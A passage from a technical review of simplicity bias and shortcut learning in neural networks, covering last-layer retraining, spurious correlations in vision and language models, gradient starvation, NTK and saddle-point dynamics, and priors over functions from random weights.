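| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

These scores were close to those of the best methods that retrain the whole network with group labels for every training image. On Waterbirds and CelebA in particular, the original networks must have extracted most of the information they needed to classify the minority groups correctly.

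The last two columns weight each group by its share of the training data, so they estimate accuracy on the training distribution. The original networks did better on this measure for all four datasets. On Waterbirds, using the background raised average accuracy from about 94% to 98%. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the network's score for a whole image is close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. The network combined two informative features, which is the right thing to do if the test images resemble the training images. The slab networks, in contrast, did not use features that would have raised their accuracy from 95% to 100%.

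CelebA fits the simplicity account even less well. The misleading feature is gender, and it is hard to see why a network would find gender easier to extract than hair colour. Gender alone also has no predictive power in the sense used so far. Most women in the dataset are not blond either, so the best classifier that sees only gender always answers "not blond" and is right for 85% of the images, the same as without gender. But gender is useful when combined with uncertain evidence about hair colour, because blond men are so rare. This correlation can explain the network's reliance on gender without any preference for simple features.

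Kirichenko and colleagues came closer to testing simplicity with images that had a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder item in the bottom half: a 7 or 9, a coat or dress, or a car or truck. They trained a ResNet-20 from scratch on these images, so pretraining could not have supplied the features. When both halves always matched the label, the networks relied on the top digit and got 0% on the worst group. A new last layer could still recover the lower digits and the clothing with high accuracy, but it did less well on the cars and trucks, the same kind of image that Shah and colleagues used. When the top digit matched the label only 99% or 95% of the time, a new last layer recovered the harder feature well in every version.

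This experiment supports the claim that networks prefer simple features, because the two halves were equally correlated with the label. It also narrows that claim. A network can fail to learn the complex feature properly when the gap in difficulty is large and the shortcut is perfect. When the gap was smaller or the shortcut was imperfect, the network learned the feature but gave it too little weight.

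For texture and shape, retraining the last layer had less effect. Retraining the last layer of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on stylized images raised the shape score from 21.4% to 34.0%, while training the whole network on those images gave 81.4%. Part of the difference therefore seems to be in the features, although the doubts about the blended images apply to these scores too.

*Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) still describes last-layer retraining as the state of the art for protecting minority groups. However, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied it to realistic medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and found that it can improve performance on the worst group, but that the retrained networks remain susceptible to spurious correlations.

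In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) asked why retraining the last layer works. Earlier papers had reported gains even when the retraining data were as unbalanced as the original training data, which suggested that ordinary training leaves some other defect in the last layer. Hill and colleagues found large improvements when the groups were better balanced than in the original data, and none when the balance was the same. They attributed the earlier gains to methods that balanced the groups indirectly. One method equalized the classes, and another gave more weight to examples that the original network got wrong, which tends to favour the minority groups. So the last layer's reliance on the shortcut depends heavily on how often the shortcut and the label occur together in its training data. These results don't settle whether simplicity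 affects which features the earlier layers learn.

### The complexity of features inside an image network

Fel, Béthune and colleagues studied those features directly in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*. They trained one ResNet-50 on ImageNet and described the activity in its second-to-last layer as a combination of 10,000 directions, about five times the number of units in that layer. Each direction is a feature in their sense, meaning something the network computes, such as a response to whiskers, that the experimenters did not choose in advance.

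To measure a feature's complexity, they tried to read its value from each layer of the network with a linear decoder. For a feature z and a network with n layers, the score is

complexity(z) = 1 − (1/n) × Σ Var(z) × R²(ℓ)

Here Var(z) is the feature's variance, which is typically about 1, and R²(ℓ) is the share of that variance that a linear decoder can explain from layer ℓ. Suppose a network has ten layers. If a decoder explains 90% of a grass-colour feature at every layer, the score is 0.1. If it explains 90% of a whisker feature at the last two layers and nothing before them, the score is 0.82. The score measures how much of the network's own computation a feature requires, so a different network could rank the same features differently. The most complex features in the study were responses to whiskers and insect legs.

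Complex features tended to appear later in training, but there were many exceptions. The correlation between a feature's complexity and how late in training a decoder could read it was close to 0.5. The study also measured each feature's importance, the average size of its contribution to the network's score for a class. After the first pass through the training data, importance had no clear relation to complexity. By the last of the 90 passes, the important features were mostly simple.

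This looks like direct evidence that a network trained on natural images is biased toward simple features, but the paper describes some complications. Features that occur in more images get a higher average importance, so simple features such as grass may score highly partly because they are common. Each complex feature also contributes little on its own, but removing the most complex ones step by step noticeably lowered accuracy, whereas the slab networks did not need their complex features at all.

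The third complication is that the direction of cause and effect is unclear. Among the most important 1% of features, complexity fell during training because the network came to compute them in earlier layers. Some features may therefore be simple because the network relies on them, rather than the reverse. The measure cannot distinguish between these explanations because it depends on the trained network. It also excludes any useful features that the network never learned.

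### Vision-language models and large language models

Large models can still be misled by correlations, even though they train on far more varied data, which might be expected to weaken any single misleading correlation. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 large vision-language models, which answer questions about images, using everyday images where a misleading part of the scene had led GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to a wrong answer. Even the best models often made such errors. The scores are lowered by the choice of questions, which had all fooled one strong model already, so they can't be used to estimate how common these errors are in ordinary use.

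Further training on synthetic examples helped the models with kinds of misleading correlation that were not in those examples, but their overall performance got worse. This is the same trade-off as with the birds. Cues from the rest of the scene are usually informative, so a model that uses them less will do worse on ordinary questions.

A medical example gives clearer numbers for a language model. *Spurious Correlations and Beyond* (2025) had models extract facts about patients' circumstances, including drug use, from text. Llama-70B wrongly reported drug use in 66.2% of the cases where the patient drank alcohol and 61.1% of those where the patient smoked. The researchers then changed only the instructions:

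| Instructions to Llama-70B | False drug-use reports, alcohol cases | False drug-use reports, smoking cases |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 66.2% | 61.1% |
| Reason step by step first | 33.8% | 25.9% |

A warning not to assume drug use without evidence lowered the alcohol figure to about 41%, and more worked examples lowered it to 45.5%. None of this changed the model's weights, so in many of these cases the model could already tell the difference but did not do so by default. The bird networks had similarly learned the core feature but underused it. The more likely explanation for the language model's behavior is that alcohol and drugs are often mentioned together in the training text. The experiment is not evidence of a preference for simple features, because a mention of alcohol is no easier to read than a mention of drugs.

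*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports a shortcut that might involve simplicity. Some grammatical patterns are more common in certain topics, and language models learned to infer the topic from the pattern. They performed worse when a familiar pattern appeared with a different topic. Sentence structure may well be easier to extract than meaning, but the study did not compare the difficulty of the two. Attributing the shortcut to the correlation between grammar and topic is also speculative for GPT-4o and Llama-4, because the researchers could not confirm that these models had trained on the dataset that contains it.

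Scale alone does not seem to remove such shortcuts. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) varied the strength of misleading associations in language models' training text and reported that the resulting errors persist in larger models. The models made these errors confidently and consistently, so the usual methods for detecting false statements missed them. When Burgert and colleagues suppressed local shape in their test, three image transformers, each with 86.6 million parameters, retained 63.6%, 73.0% and 75.8% of their accuracy. Since the models are the same size, the differences must come from how they were designed and trained.

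The evidence on pretraining is mixed. Of those three transformers, CLIP, which was trained on images paired with text, came closest to people, but another with no language training was only slightly behind. Pretraining did not stop the ResNet-50 from relying on the background in Waterbirds, or BERT from doing badly on minority groups in MultiNLI. But it may explain why the core features were so easy to recover in these networks, since the starting point also mattered in the slab experiments.

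Nearly all the experiments on large models measure whether a model follows a correlation, without measuring which feature is simpler or giving the two features equal predictive power. They also leave out many newer systems. *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, for instance, did not test models trained to reason before answering, though step-by-step reasoning reduced the false drug-use reports most.

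## Why does gradient training settle on the easy feature?

In the controlled experiments, networks preferred an easy feature even when a harder one predicted the label at least as well. An explanation has to cover both why gradient descent learns the easy feature first and why it then leaves the harder one unlearned or underused. The second is less obvious, because a network that has learned colour still has plenty of weights left to learn shape. The usual answer is that gradient descent changes weights only in response to errors, and few errors remain once colour gives the right label for every training example.

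### A worked example with two features

Logistic regression shows this in its simplest form. It is a network with a single layer, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results to get a score, and converts the score into a probability for each label. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and suppose that colour always has the value 3y and shape the value y. Both features predict the label perfectly, but colour varies on a scale three times as large. If colour has weight a and shape has weight b, the score in favour of the correct label is the same for every example:

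m = 3a + b

The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, which here equals log(1 + eᵐ) − m. The model gives the wrong label a probability of q = 1/(1 + eᵐ). Both weights start at zero, and each step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 adds 3q to the colour weight and q to the shape weight. The last column shows the shape weight in a separate run where shape is the only feature.

| Steps | Colour weight | Shape weight | Probability given to the wrong label | Shape weight without colour |
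|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.67% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.52 | 0.51 | 0.63% | 0.88 |
| 3 | 1.54 | 0.51 | 0.59% | 1.17 |
| 100 | 2.11 | 0.70 | 0.09% | 4.59 |

The first step reduces the error from 50% to 0.67%, so the second step is about 75 times smaller than the first. Most of that reduction comes from colour. After 100 steps the shape weight is only 0.70, compared with 4.59 when the model has to rely on shape. Whenever colour and shape disagree on a test object, colour contributes 6.3 to the score and shape 0.7, so the model classifies the object by colour.

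The nine-to-one ratio between these contributions depends only on the scales of the two features. The shrinking gradient stops the shape weight from growing as large as it would if shape were the only feature. The example contains no objects with a misleading colour. If it did, the errors on those objects would stay large and would push weight towards shape. The ambiguous examples in the noisy slab experiment should likewise have pushed weight towards the slabs, but the networks memorized most of them, perhaps because there were so few that memorizing them was easier than learning the slab pattern.

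### Gradient starvation

This effect is called *gradient starvation*. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term for cases where frequent features slow down the learning of rare ones. In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) developed the idea into a more general theory of networks trained with cross-entropy.

The theory applies to extremely wide networks, whose weights hardly move from their starting values during training. The output of such a network is approximately a linear function of its weights, which makes the mathematics manageable. Researchers call this the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime, after the matrix that governs how the outputs change. Pezeshki and colleagues also assume two classes, training with weight decay, and only two interacting features.

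Each feature i has a strength sᵢ, which measures how much the network's outputs can change along that feature, and a response zᵢ, which measures how far the network's outputs actually follow it. Write zⱼ* for the response to feature j at the end of training. Feature i starves feature j if

dzⱼ*/d(sᵢ²) < 0

Making feature i stronger leaves the trained network less responsive to feature j. By the main theorem, this happens whenever j is the weaker of the two and they are coupled, which means roughly that the same training examples contain both. If each feature had its own examples, learning one would not change the errors on the other's examples. The proof relies on an approximation that holds when the coupling is weak.

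The theorem's features are mutually perpendicular directions (singular vectors) in a matrix that describes how the network's outputs on the training data depend on its weights. They don't quite match the features in the experiments. For example, colour and shape in the logistic regression always vary together, so they would be one feature in the theory. A feature's strength also depends on both how well it predicts the label and how easily the network can extract it, as Hermann and colleagues point out. The theorem therefore explains how a strong feature holds back a weak one, but not why simple features should be the strong ones.

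In a small demonstration, Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network with 500 hidden units on two crescent-shaped groups of points. When no straight line could separate the groups, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. The researchers then moved the groups slightly, so that a straight line could just separate them, and the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, weight decay, dropout (which switches off random units during training) and a different optimiser did not bring back the curved boundary.

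If vanishing gradients are the cause, a network should learn more features when training keeps it from becoming too confident. Pezeshki and colleagues tested this by replacing weight decay with a penalty on the size of the network's outputs. They call this method spectral decoupling because, in their equations, it removes the coupling between features. They trained networks to tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, using coloured images. Colour matched the label for 80% to 90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. Networks reached 23.7% accuracy on the test images with ordinary training and 68.4% with spectral decoupling, while a network trained on greyscale images reached 73.0%.

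The network still learned colour when trained with the new penalty, spectral decoupling. On images that contained only a misleading colour, the networks from both methods scored 9.4%, but the one trained with spectral decoupling was much less confident, so the digit could outweigh the colour when both were present. This fits the theory well, but it is weaker evidence about simplicity, because colour was the better predictor in training as well as the easier feature. The experimenters had made a quarter of the labels wrong, so the digits could predict at most 75% of them. They also used the test distribution to choose the strength of the penalty, which would be impossible if the shift were unknown.

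### Proofs for networks with one hidden layer

Shah and colleagues proved a result about simplicity itself, for a stylized version of their slab data. Each example has d coordinates. The first is linear and equals 1 for one class and −1 for the other. The second is a 3-slab, with one class at 0 and the other divided between −1 and 1. The remaining d − 2 coordinates are random noise. The network has k hidden units:

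f(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ · ReLU(Σᵢ wᵢⱼxᵢ)

ReLU returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Theorem 1 says that, with high probability, the network soon has a very low test error, and the weights of every hidden unit j satisfy

- linear coordinate: |w₁ⱼ| ≈ 2/√k
- slab coordinate: |w₂ⱼ| = O(1/(√(dk) · log d))

The O notation gives an upper bound up to a constant factor, so the linear weight is roughly √d times as large as the slab weight, which hardly changes from its starting value. The theorem still holds when the network has many more weights than training examples.

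The proof assumes that training changes only the first layer, so each output weight vⱼ stays at its random starting value of 1/√k or −1/√k. It also assumes small starting weights in the first layer, a number of examples at least of order d², and a fixed number of large-batch training steps. The loss is hinge loss, which is exactly zero once an example's score in favour of the correct label reaches 1.

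A rough calculation explains the result. At the start, the many noise coordinates largely determine which examples activate a hidden unit, so each unit is active on an almost random half of the data. The gradient on a coordinate is then proportional to the average of that coordinate times the label. This average is large for the linear coordinate but close to zero for the slab, where the values −1 and 1 cancel, so the slab gets almost no gradient at first. Linear weights of 2/√k also give each example a score of about 1, where hinge loss stops producing a gradient.

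This calculation cannot explain why networks preferred 5-slabs to 7-slabs, because the averages cancel for both. It also doesn't show what happens if training continues much longer with cross-entropy loss, which never reaches zero.

Morwani and colleagues dealt with long training, and they also proposed a definition that does not require anyone to name the features in advance. Suppose P is a projection that keeps only a few directions of the input, and P⊥ keeps all the others. A network f has their form of simplicity bias if

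f(Px + P⊥x′) ≈ f(x)

for typical inputs x and x′, and a second network can still classify accurately from P⊥x alone. One can think of this as a version of the randomization test. Take a few directions from one image and everything else from another, and the network answers as if it had seen only the first image, although the parts it ignored were enough to find the label.

They proved that this happens for a broad class of datasets in which the features are independent of one another within each class. One feature must separate the classes linearly, while the others can separate them only with a nonlinear boundary. A network with one infinitely wide hidden layer then ends up depending on the linear feature alone, however many others there are. The theorem assumes that training converges and that some technical conditions hold. It also requires the linear feature to be large enough. When the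 values of the other features include −1, 0 and 1, the linear feature must be at least 1 in one class and at most −1 in the other.

The proof uses an earlier result that such networks converge to the classifier with the largest margin for a given size of weights. Shah and colleagues instead measured the margin by distance in the input. A nonlinear feature may increase that distance, but computing it requires weights, and when the size of the weights is limited, it is more efficient to use them all on the linear feature. Training can therefore converge to a network that relies on the simple feature, as well as get stuck at one along the way.

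Morwani and colleagues report that one-hidden-layer networks trained on Waterbirds and on a small set of ImageNet classes also depend on a low-dimensional projection. However, a low-dimensional function need not be simple. A network that used only one 7-slab feature would depend on a single direction, and it would satisfy the definition if the other features were predictive.

Both theorems concern data that a straight boundary can separate. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, dropped that restriction and studied networks that start from very small weights. At first the outputs are close to zero, so every example has nearly the same error and the hidden units grow almost independently. Units whose responses correlate most strongly with the label grow fastest. The important units soon point in a few directions, and adding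 more units does not add more directions.

Tsoy and Konstantinov's main example resembles the XOR function, which is 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. One class forms clusters on opposite sides of the origin along one axis, and the other class does the same along a second axis. The important units settle on the directions of these four clusters. Tsoy and Konstantinov argue that the bias grows as training continues, because the weights on the four directions keep growing until everything else the network could detect becomes negligible. This step depends on an assumption about how a four-unit network behaves, which they support with simulations but do not prove.

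They looked for the same effect in a ResNet-18 trained on digits joined to photographs, this time with ten classes. At various points in training, they trained a linear classifier on the network's last-layer features to identify the photograph's class when the digit gave no clue. Its accuracy never exceeded about 45%, compared with about 90% for a network trained on the photographs alone. With light regularization, accuracy fell by about 8 percentage points between epochs 64 and 256. Without regularization, accuracy did not fall, but the classifier needed much larger weights. So the features still contained information about the photographs late in training, but the signal was weaker.

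### Availability and predictive power

The theorems compare features that all predict the label perfectly. To see how availability trades off against predictive power, Hermann and colleagues built datasets in which they could vary each separately. Each example has two hidden values, a core feature and a shortcut. The sign of the core feature matches the label 90% of the time, and they can set how often the sign of the shortcut does. They convert the two values into an input of 100 numbers and multiply each feature's contribution by a scale factor. A larger factor makes a feature more available but no more predictive. They can also make a feature less available by passing it through random nonlinear layers, which a network has to undo.

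Even the best possible classifier relies somewhat on an imperfect shortcut, so Hermann and colleagues measured how much more a network relied on it than that classifier did. Networks preferred the more available feature when the shortcut and the core feature both had 90% predictive power. They preferred the shortcut even when it was less predictive, if its scale was large enough relative to the core feature's. A shortcut with 85% predictive power and 64 times the core feature's scale clearly influenced networks more than it would the best classifier, and this excess increased with network depth.

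Linear networks had little such bias, unlike the logistic regression above, because here each feature is sometimes wrong. The data therefore determine a best set of weights, and a linear model can compensate for a feature's small scale with a larger weight. In the logistic regression example, the two features always agreed, so the data didn't favor any particular combination of them, and the result depended on their scales.

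Hermann and colleagues also used the NTK to predict which feature a wide two-layer ReLU network should favour. For a feature with predictive power ρ, let μ be the distance of each class average from zero, in standard deviations, and let α be the feature's scale. The network favours the more available feature if that feature also has the larger αμ. Since μ is about 1.28 for a predictive power of 90% and 1.04 for 85%, the network should favour an 85% shortcut over a 90% core feature once the shortcut's scale is more than about 1.24 times the core feature's. The theory gives only the direction of the bias. It assumes tightly clustered data and approximates the kernel with a polynomial. The features differ only in the ninth derivative of its sensitivity measure, so small changes in scale should have very little effect.

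In images, a feature can be more available because it covers more pixels. A ResNet-18 trained on images of a circle and a square, each with a colour that predicted the label, relied more on the larger shape, even when the smaller one was the better predictor. This may partly explain why backgrounds are common shortcuts.

The Waterbirds dataset provides a more natural test. Hermann and colleagues kept the bird's predictive power at 99% and varied that of the background. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds with the wrong background fell much further than it would for a statistically optimal classifier. They then made the background less available by enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background or taking away its colour. Each change improved accuracy on the conflicting images. The changes did not alter the correlation between background and label, so that correlation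 alone cannot explain the improvement. These results are better evidence than a low worst-group score that something other than predictive power, though not necessarily simplicity, affects which feature the network uses.

### Spectral bias and the order of learning

Another explanation for why some features come first is spectral bias, the tendency of networks to learn low-frequency functions before high-frequency ones. A low-frequency function changes gradually with its input, while a high-frequency one rises and falls many times over the same range. A classifier for a 7-slab has to switch class more often than one for a 5-slab, so spectral bias could explain the preference for 5-slabs over 7-slabs, which the calculation for Theorem 1 could not.

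The NTK makes this more precise. For a very wide network trained with squared-error loss, one can divide the target function into components, each with its own eigenvalue λ, a number that sets how fast the network learns it. After training for time t with learning rate η, the share of a component that the network has not yet learned is

e^(−ηλt)

If two components have eigenvalues of 9 and 1, the network has learned only 28% of the slower one by the time it has learned 95% of the faster one. For common architectures, the components with large eigenvalues are simple functions, according to the review of earlier work in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024). That review treats this as separate from the claim that random weights already favour simple functions.

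Networks of ordinary size learn in a similar order. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes an experiment by Kalimeris and colleagues in which a linear classifier could account for most of what a network had learned early in training, and the network learned more complex functions later. However, *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization* (2026) notes that the literature defines "simple" in several ways that are not equivalent, including by frequency and by sensitivity to changes in the input.

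The order of learning also does not determine which features a network relies on in the end. In the formula above, the components do not interact, so the slower one eventually catches up. With cross-entropy loss, gradient starvation can prevent the slower one from catching up, because learning one feature reduces the gradient for the others.

A shortcut can also keep its advantage under squared-error loss, for a different reason. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analysed linear networks on data that form clusters, with most examples in clusters that share the shortcut. Larger clusters produce larger eigenvalues, so the network learns the shortcut first. To see what happens after training, suppose the cluster centres are perpendicular to one another and at distance 1 from zero. The weight on a cluster that contains a share π of the data is then

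π/(σ² + π)

where σ² is the average variance within the clusters. If two clusters contain 90% and 10% of the data and the variance is 1, their weights are 0.47 and 0.09. If the variance is only 0.01, the weights are 0.99 and 0.91. The majority cluster dominates in the first case because a linear model cannot fit widely scattered data exactly, and mistakes on the majority are more costly overall.

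Lim and colleagues show that this imbalance can persist even with a penalty that keeps the margin under control, so a preference for large margins is not the only cause of shortcut learning. In image datasets such as Waterbirds and CelebA, they also found that shortcuts had lower predictive power than the core features but aligned better with the top eigenvalues. In their theory, however, the shortcut's eigenvalues are large because most training examples contain it, so an equally common complex feature could have the same advantage.

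### From saddle to saddle

The NTK describes networks whose weights barely change, and such networks cannot learn new internal features. A different theory covers networks that start with very small weights, where training often proceeds in stages. The loss stays almost constant for a while, drops suddenly, then levels off again. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) attributes these stages to saddle points that the weights pass during training. At a saddle point the gradient is zero, but the loss still falls in some directions, so training slows nearby without stopping for good.

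Zhang and colleagues define simplicity as the number of effective units a network uses, where a unit is a hidden neuron, a convolutional filter or an attention head. A wide network can behave like a narrow one. If two neurons have identical weights, they receive identical gradients and stay identical, so they act as a single neuron. They prove that for any weights at which a narrow network has zero gradient, a wider network has weights that compute the same function and also give zero gradient. The best solution with one unit is therefore usually a saddle point for a network with many units. The same is true of the best solution with two units, and so on until there are enough units to fit the data.

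Training tends to visit these saddles in order because the weights grow much faster in some directions than in others. In a two-layer linear network, they grow exponentially at a rate set by the singular values of the correlation between inputs and outputs. If the weights start at about 0.001 and the second singular value is a third of the first, the weights in the first direction grow to about 1 while those in the second reach only about 0.01. The network acts as if it had one unit until it nears the next saddle, where the weights in a second direction begin to grow noticeably.

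The results about narrow solutions hold for fully connected, convolutional and attention layers. The account of how training moves between these solutions is partly heuristic, and the detailed analysis covers only two-layer networks with linear or quadratic units. The same architecture can learn smoothly, without stages, if it starts from different weights. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) proves that the best direction for leaving the first saddle in these networks has one dominant singular value in the deeper layers. In layer 16, it is at least twice as large as any other. The paper suggests that training then moves on to further saddles, but does not prove it.

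Combined with gradient starvation, the theory gives a plausible reason why a network stops at a simple solution. Each new stage needs some remaining loss to drive it, so if a function with few units already classifies every training example confidently, there is almost no gradient left to start the next stage. But a function with few units can still use several features, because a single unit can combine them by giving a weight to each.

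Whether training learns simple features first also depends on the optimiser. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, compared SGD with Muon, a newer optimiser used to train large language models such as DeepSeek-V4. Muon rescales each update to have the same size in all its main directions. In the linear networks of the theory, a simplified version of Muon avoids the saddles and learns every direction at the same speed, so the order from simple to complex disappears. This can be a disadvantage. In a toy task with seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output, a network trained with SGD learned the rule common to all of them and applied it to pairings it had never seen, while one trained with the simplified Muon memorised the training pairings.

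Dragutinović and colleagues also trained networks on images of handwritten digits with one extra bright pixel, whose position depended on the digit, so the digit and the pixel each predicted the label perfectly. When the two disagreed in a test image, the network trained with SGD followed the digit more often, and the one trained with Muon followed the pixel more often. By most definitions the pixel is the simpler feature, since a network can read it by checking only a few fixed positions, yet SGD favoured the digit, which covers far more of the image. As they made the pixel brighter, SGD went from better than Muon to worse at recognizing digits without the pixel.

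## What does the bias towards simple functions claim, and how good is the evidence?

Gradient starvation, spectral bias and saddle points all explain the preference for easy features by how training changes the weights. The claim about whole functions is that a bias towards simple ones exists before training. If far more weight settings produce simple functions than complex ones, a network with random weights will probably compute a simple function, and training may preserve that preference. There is strong evidence that small networks with random weights favour simple functions, but rougher evidence that training preserves the preference.

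### From weights to functions

Valle Pérez and colleagues call the map from weights to functions the parameter-function map. Many weight settings produce the same function. For example, doubling every weight in the last layer doubles the network's score but leaves its yes-or-no answers unchanged.

For random weights, the prior P(f) is the total probability of all the settings that produce f:

P(f) = ∫ 1[N(θ) = f] p(θ) dθ

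Here θ stands for all the weights, p(θ) is the distribution they come from, and N(θ) is the function they produce. The bracketed term is 1 when that function is f and 0 otherwise.

We can work out a small case by hand with the colour bit c and shape bit s. A single unit outputs 1 when w₁c + w₂s is positive, and both its weights are drawn independently from the same bell curve centred on zero.

| Weights | Function | P(f) |
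|---|---|---|
| both negative | always 0 | 1/4 |
| both positive | c or s | 1/4 |
| w₁ positive, w₂ negative, w₁ larger in size | c | 1/8 |
| w₁ positive, w₂ negative, w₂ larger in size | c and not s | 1/8 |
| w₂ positive, w₁ negative, w₂ larger in size | s | 1/8 |
| w₂ positive, w₁ negative, w₁ larger in size | s and not c | 1/8 |

The unit can compute only six of the sixteen functions of two bits. Of these six, the constant function is twice as likely as the colour rule, although nobody designed the unit to produce it more often. The colour and shape rules are equally likely because the unit handles both inputs in the same way.

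### The coding theorem and the bound

The upper bound behind the function-level claim is

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Experiments use a computable proxy for Kolmogorov complexity as K(f). The numbers a and b depend on the network and the proxy but not on f. If a is 1, every 10 extra bits of complexity reduce the upper bound on P(f) by a factor of about a thousand.

The bound is modelled on a result in algorithmic information theory, the field that studies Kolmogorov complexity. Suppose someone writes a program for a universal computer by tossing coins. The chance of producing a particular program of length l is 2^(−l), so a string x comes up with a probability of at least 2^(−K(x)), thanks to its shortest program alone. Levin's coding theorem of 1974 says that all the longer programs for x add little:

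2^(−K(x)) ≤ P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x) + constant)

The constant does not depend on x. (The theorem uses a version of K in which no valid program is the beginning of another.)

A neural network is not a universal computer, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, point out that the proof of the upper half depends on P(x) being uncomputable, whereas one can estimate a network's P(f) by sampling weights. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018) derived a weaker bound for computable maps. For a neural network, the map's inputs are weight settings and its outputs are whole functions.

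Such a bound holds because frequent outputs can be given short descriptions. A program that contains the map can run it on every input, count how often each output occurs, and assign short codewords to the common outputs, using about log₂(1/P(x)) bits for an output x with probability P(x). The map, the size of its input set and the codeword are enough to reproduce x, so K(x) cannot be much more than their combined length. If the map is simple, an output with high probability must therefore be simple too.

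The network bound only limits how probable an output can be from above, so a simple output may still be rare. Parity functions are a likely example. Levin's theorem also includes a lower bound, which the network result lacks. Dingle and colleagues partly fill this gap with a statistical result that outputs found by random sampling will typically lie close to the upper bound on a logarithmic scale.

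Valle Pérez and colleagues list the conditions that Dingle and colleagues place on the map:

- Describing the map takes far fewer bits than describing a typical output.
- The map has many more inputs than outputs, so that some outputs can be more probable than others.
- The number of outputs is large.
- The map is nonlinear.
- The map does not mainly produce pseudorandom outputs, such as the digits of π, which have short programs but look complex to every practical proxy.

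They argue that neural networks meet all five, though they call the last the least understood. Networks meet the first, they say, because the description of a network grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs n, while a typical function of n yes-or-no inputs takes 2ⁿ bits to describe. This argument is conclusive for large n. With seven inputs, however, a typical function takes only 128 bits, and a program that builds and runs a network could easily be longer.

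The conditions also do not guarantee any bias, since a map could satisfy them and still produce every output equally often. Dingle and colleagues' argument describes the form any bias will take, but experiments are needed to find out whether networks have one.

### Counting functions of seven inputs

The seven-input network of Valle Pérez and colleagues had two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units. In their largest run they drew ten billion weight settings. When they ranked the functions by frequency, the probabilities closely followed Zipf's law, in which the r-th most common function has the probability

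P = 1/(r ln N)

where N = 2¹²⁸ is the number of possible functions. The most common function then has a probability of about 1%, and the tenth about 0.1%. If all functions were equally likely, each would have a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. The formula has no adjustable parameters, so the close fit is impressive. Valle Pérez and colleagues infer that P(f) varies over 39 orders of magnitude, but ten billion samples can reveal only about the first ten of these.

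The complexity proxy, Lempel-Ziv, comes from a compression algorithm that reads a function's 128-bit string and builds a dictionary of its distinct patterns. The complexity score is the number of patterns in the dictionary, averaged over forward and backward readings, times seven (log₂ 128). The two constant strings score 7 by definition.

This proxy is crude for such short strings. One more word in one direction adds 3.5 to the score. Random strings can score as high as 179, although writing one out takes at most about 128 bits. Mingard and colleagues acknowledge that the measure stretches the top of the scale, but consider this unimportant because they are mostly interested in simpler functions.

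The score also depends on the order in which experimenters list the inputs. A fully connected network with random weights treats all its input variables alike, so renaming them leaves P(f) unchanged but rearranges the string and can change the score. Valle Pérez and colleagues list the inputs in numerical order and say that any simple ordering has a negligible effect. A complicated ordering could make a simple function look random, but describing that ordering would take many bits. This is a reasonable defence of the general trend, though small differences in score between two functions mean little.

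Valle Pérez and colleagues found similar patterns when they replaced Lempel-Ziv complexity with the length of the shortest logical expression they could find for each function, or with how often changing an input changes the output. The measures correlate imperfectly, and these results don't show which one best captures the regularities of real data.

Ard Louis of the University of Oxford co-authored the work on both the general bound and this experiment, so independent support matters. De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd reached a related conclusion in a 2018 paper cited by Mingard and colleagues, *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*. Using a mathematical approximation for wide networks, they found that random networks compute functions whose outputs change much less with their inputs than the outputs of randomly chosen functions do.

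### Functions that nearly always give the same answer

A function that outputs 0 for almost every input is simple by any of these measures. Part of the bias could therefore be just a bias towards functions that give the same answer for nearly every input. Researchers describe the balance between zeros and ones by its entropy, which is 0 when all the outputs are the same and 1 when half are zeros and half are ones.

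In *Neural networks are a priori biased towards boolean functions with low entropy* (2019), Mingard and colleagues proved that this preference exists. For a single unit without a bias term (a constant added to the weighted sum), every possible number of ones in the output is equally likely. In the two-bit table, for example, the functions have zero, one, two or three ones, and each number has a total probability of 1/4.

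With seven inputs, about 99% of all functions have between 50 and 78 ones among their 128 outputs, because there are so many ways to arrange that many ones. The single unit has only a 23% probability of producing a function in this range, and a 1/128 probability of producing the function that always outputs 0. The 2019 paper also proved that in infinitely wide ReLU networks the preference for low entropy grows stronger with each added layer.

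Among functions with the same entropy, networks also favoured those with low Lempel-Ziv complexity, according to Mingard and colleagues' summary of the 2019 results. For instance, the alternating function 0101… has the highest possible entropy, yet it came up much more often than the average function with that entropy. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that complexity also mattered separately from entropy after training. They used only target functions with equal numbers of zeros and ones, and therefore equal entropy, and the networks still made more errors on unseen inputs when the target was more complex.

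The distinction matters for trained networks because a training set with equal numbers of both labels already rules out functions that are nearly constant on similar data. The prior can only help choose among the remaining functions through the other part of the bias.

### Networks with a weaker bias

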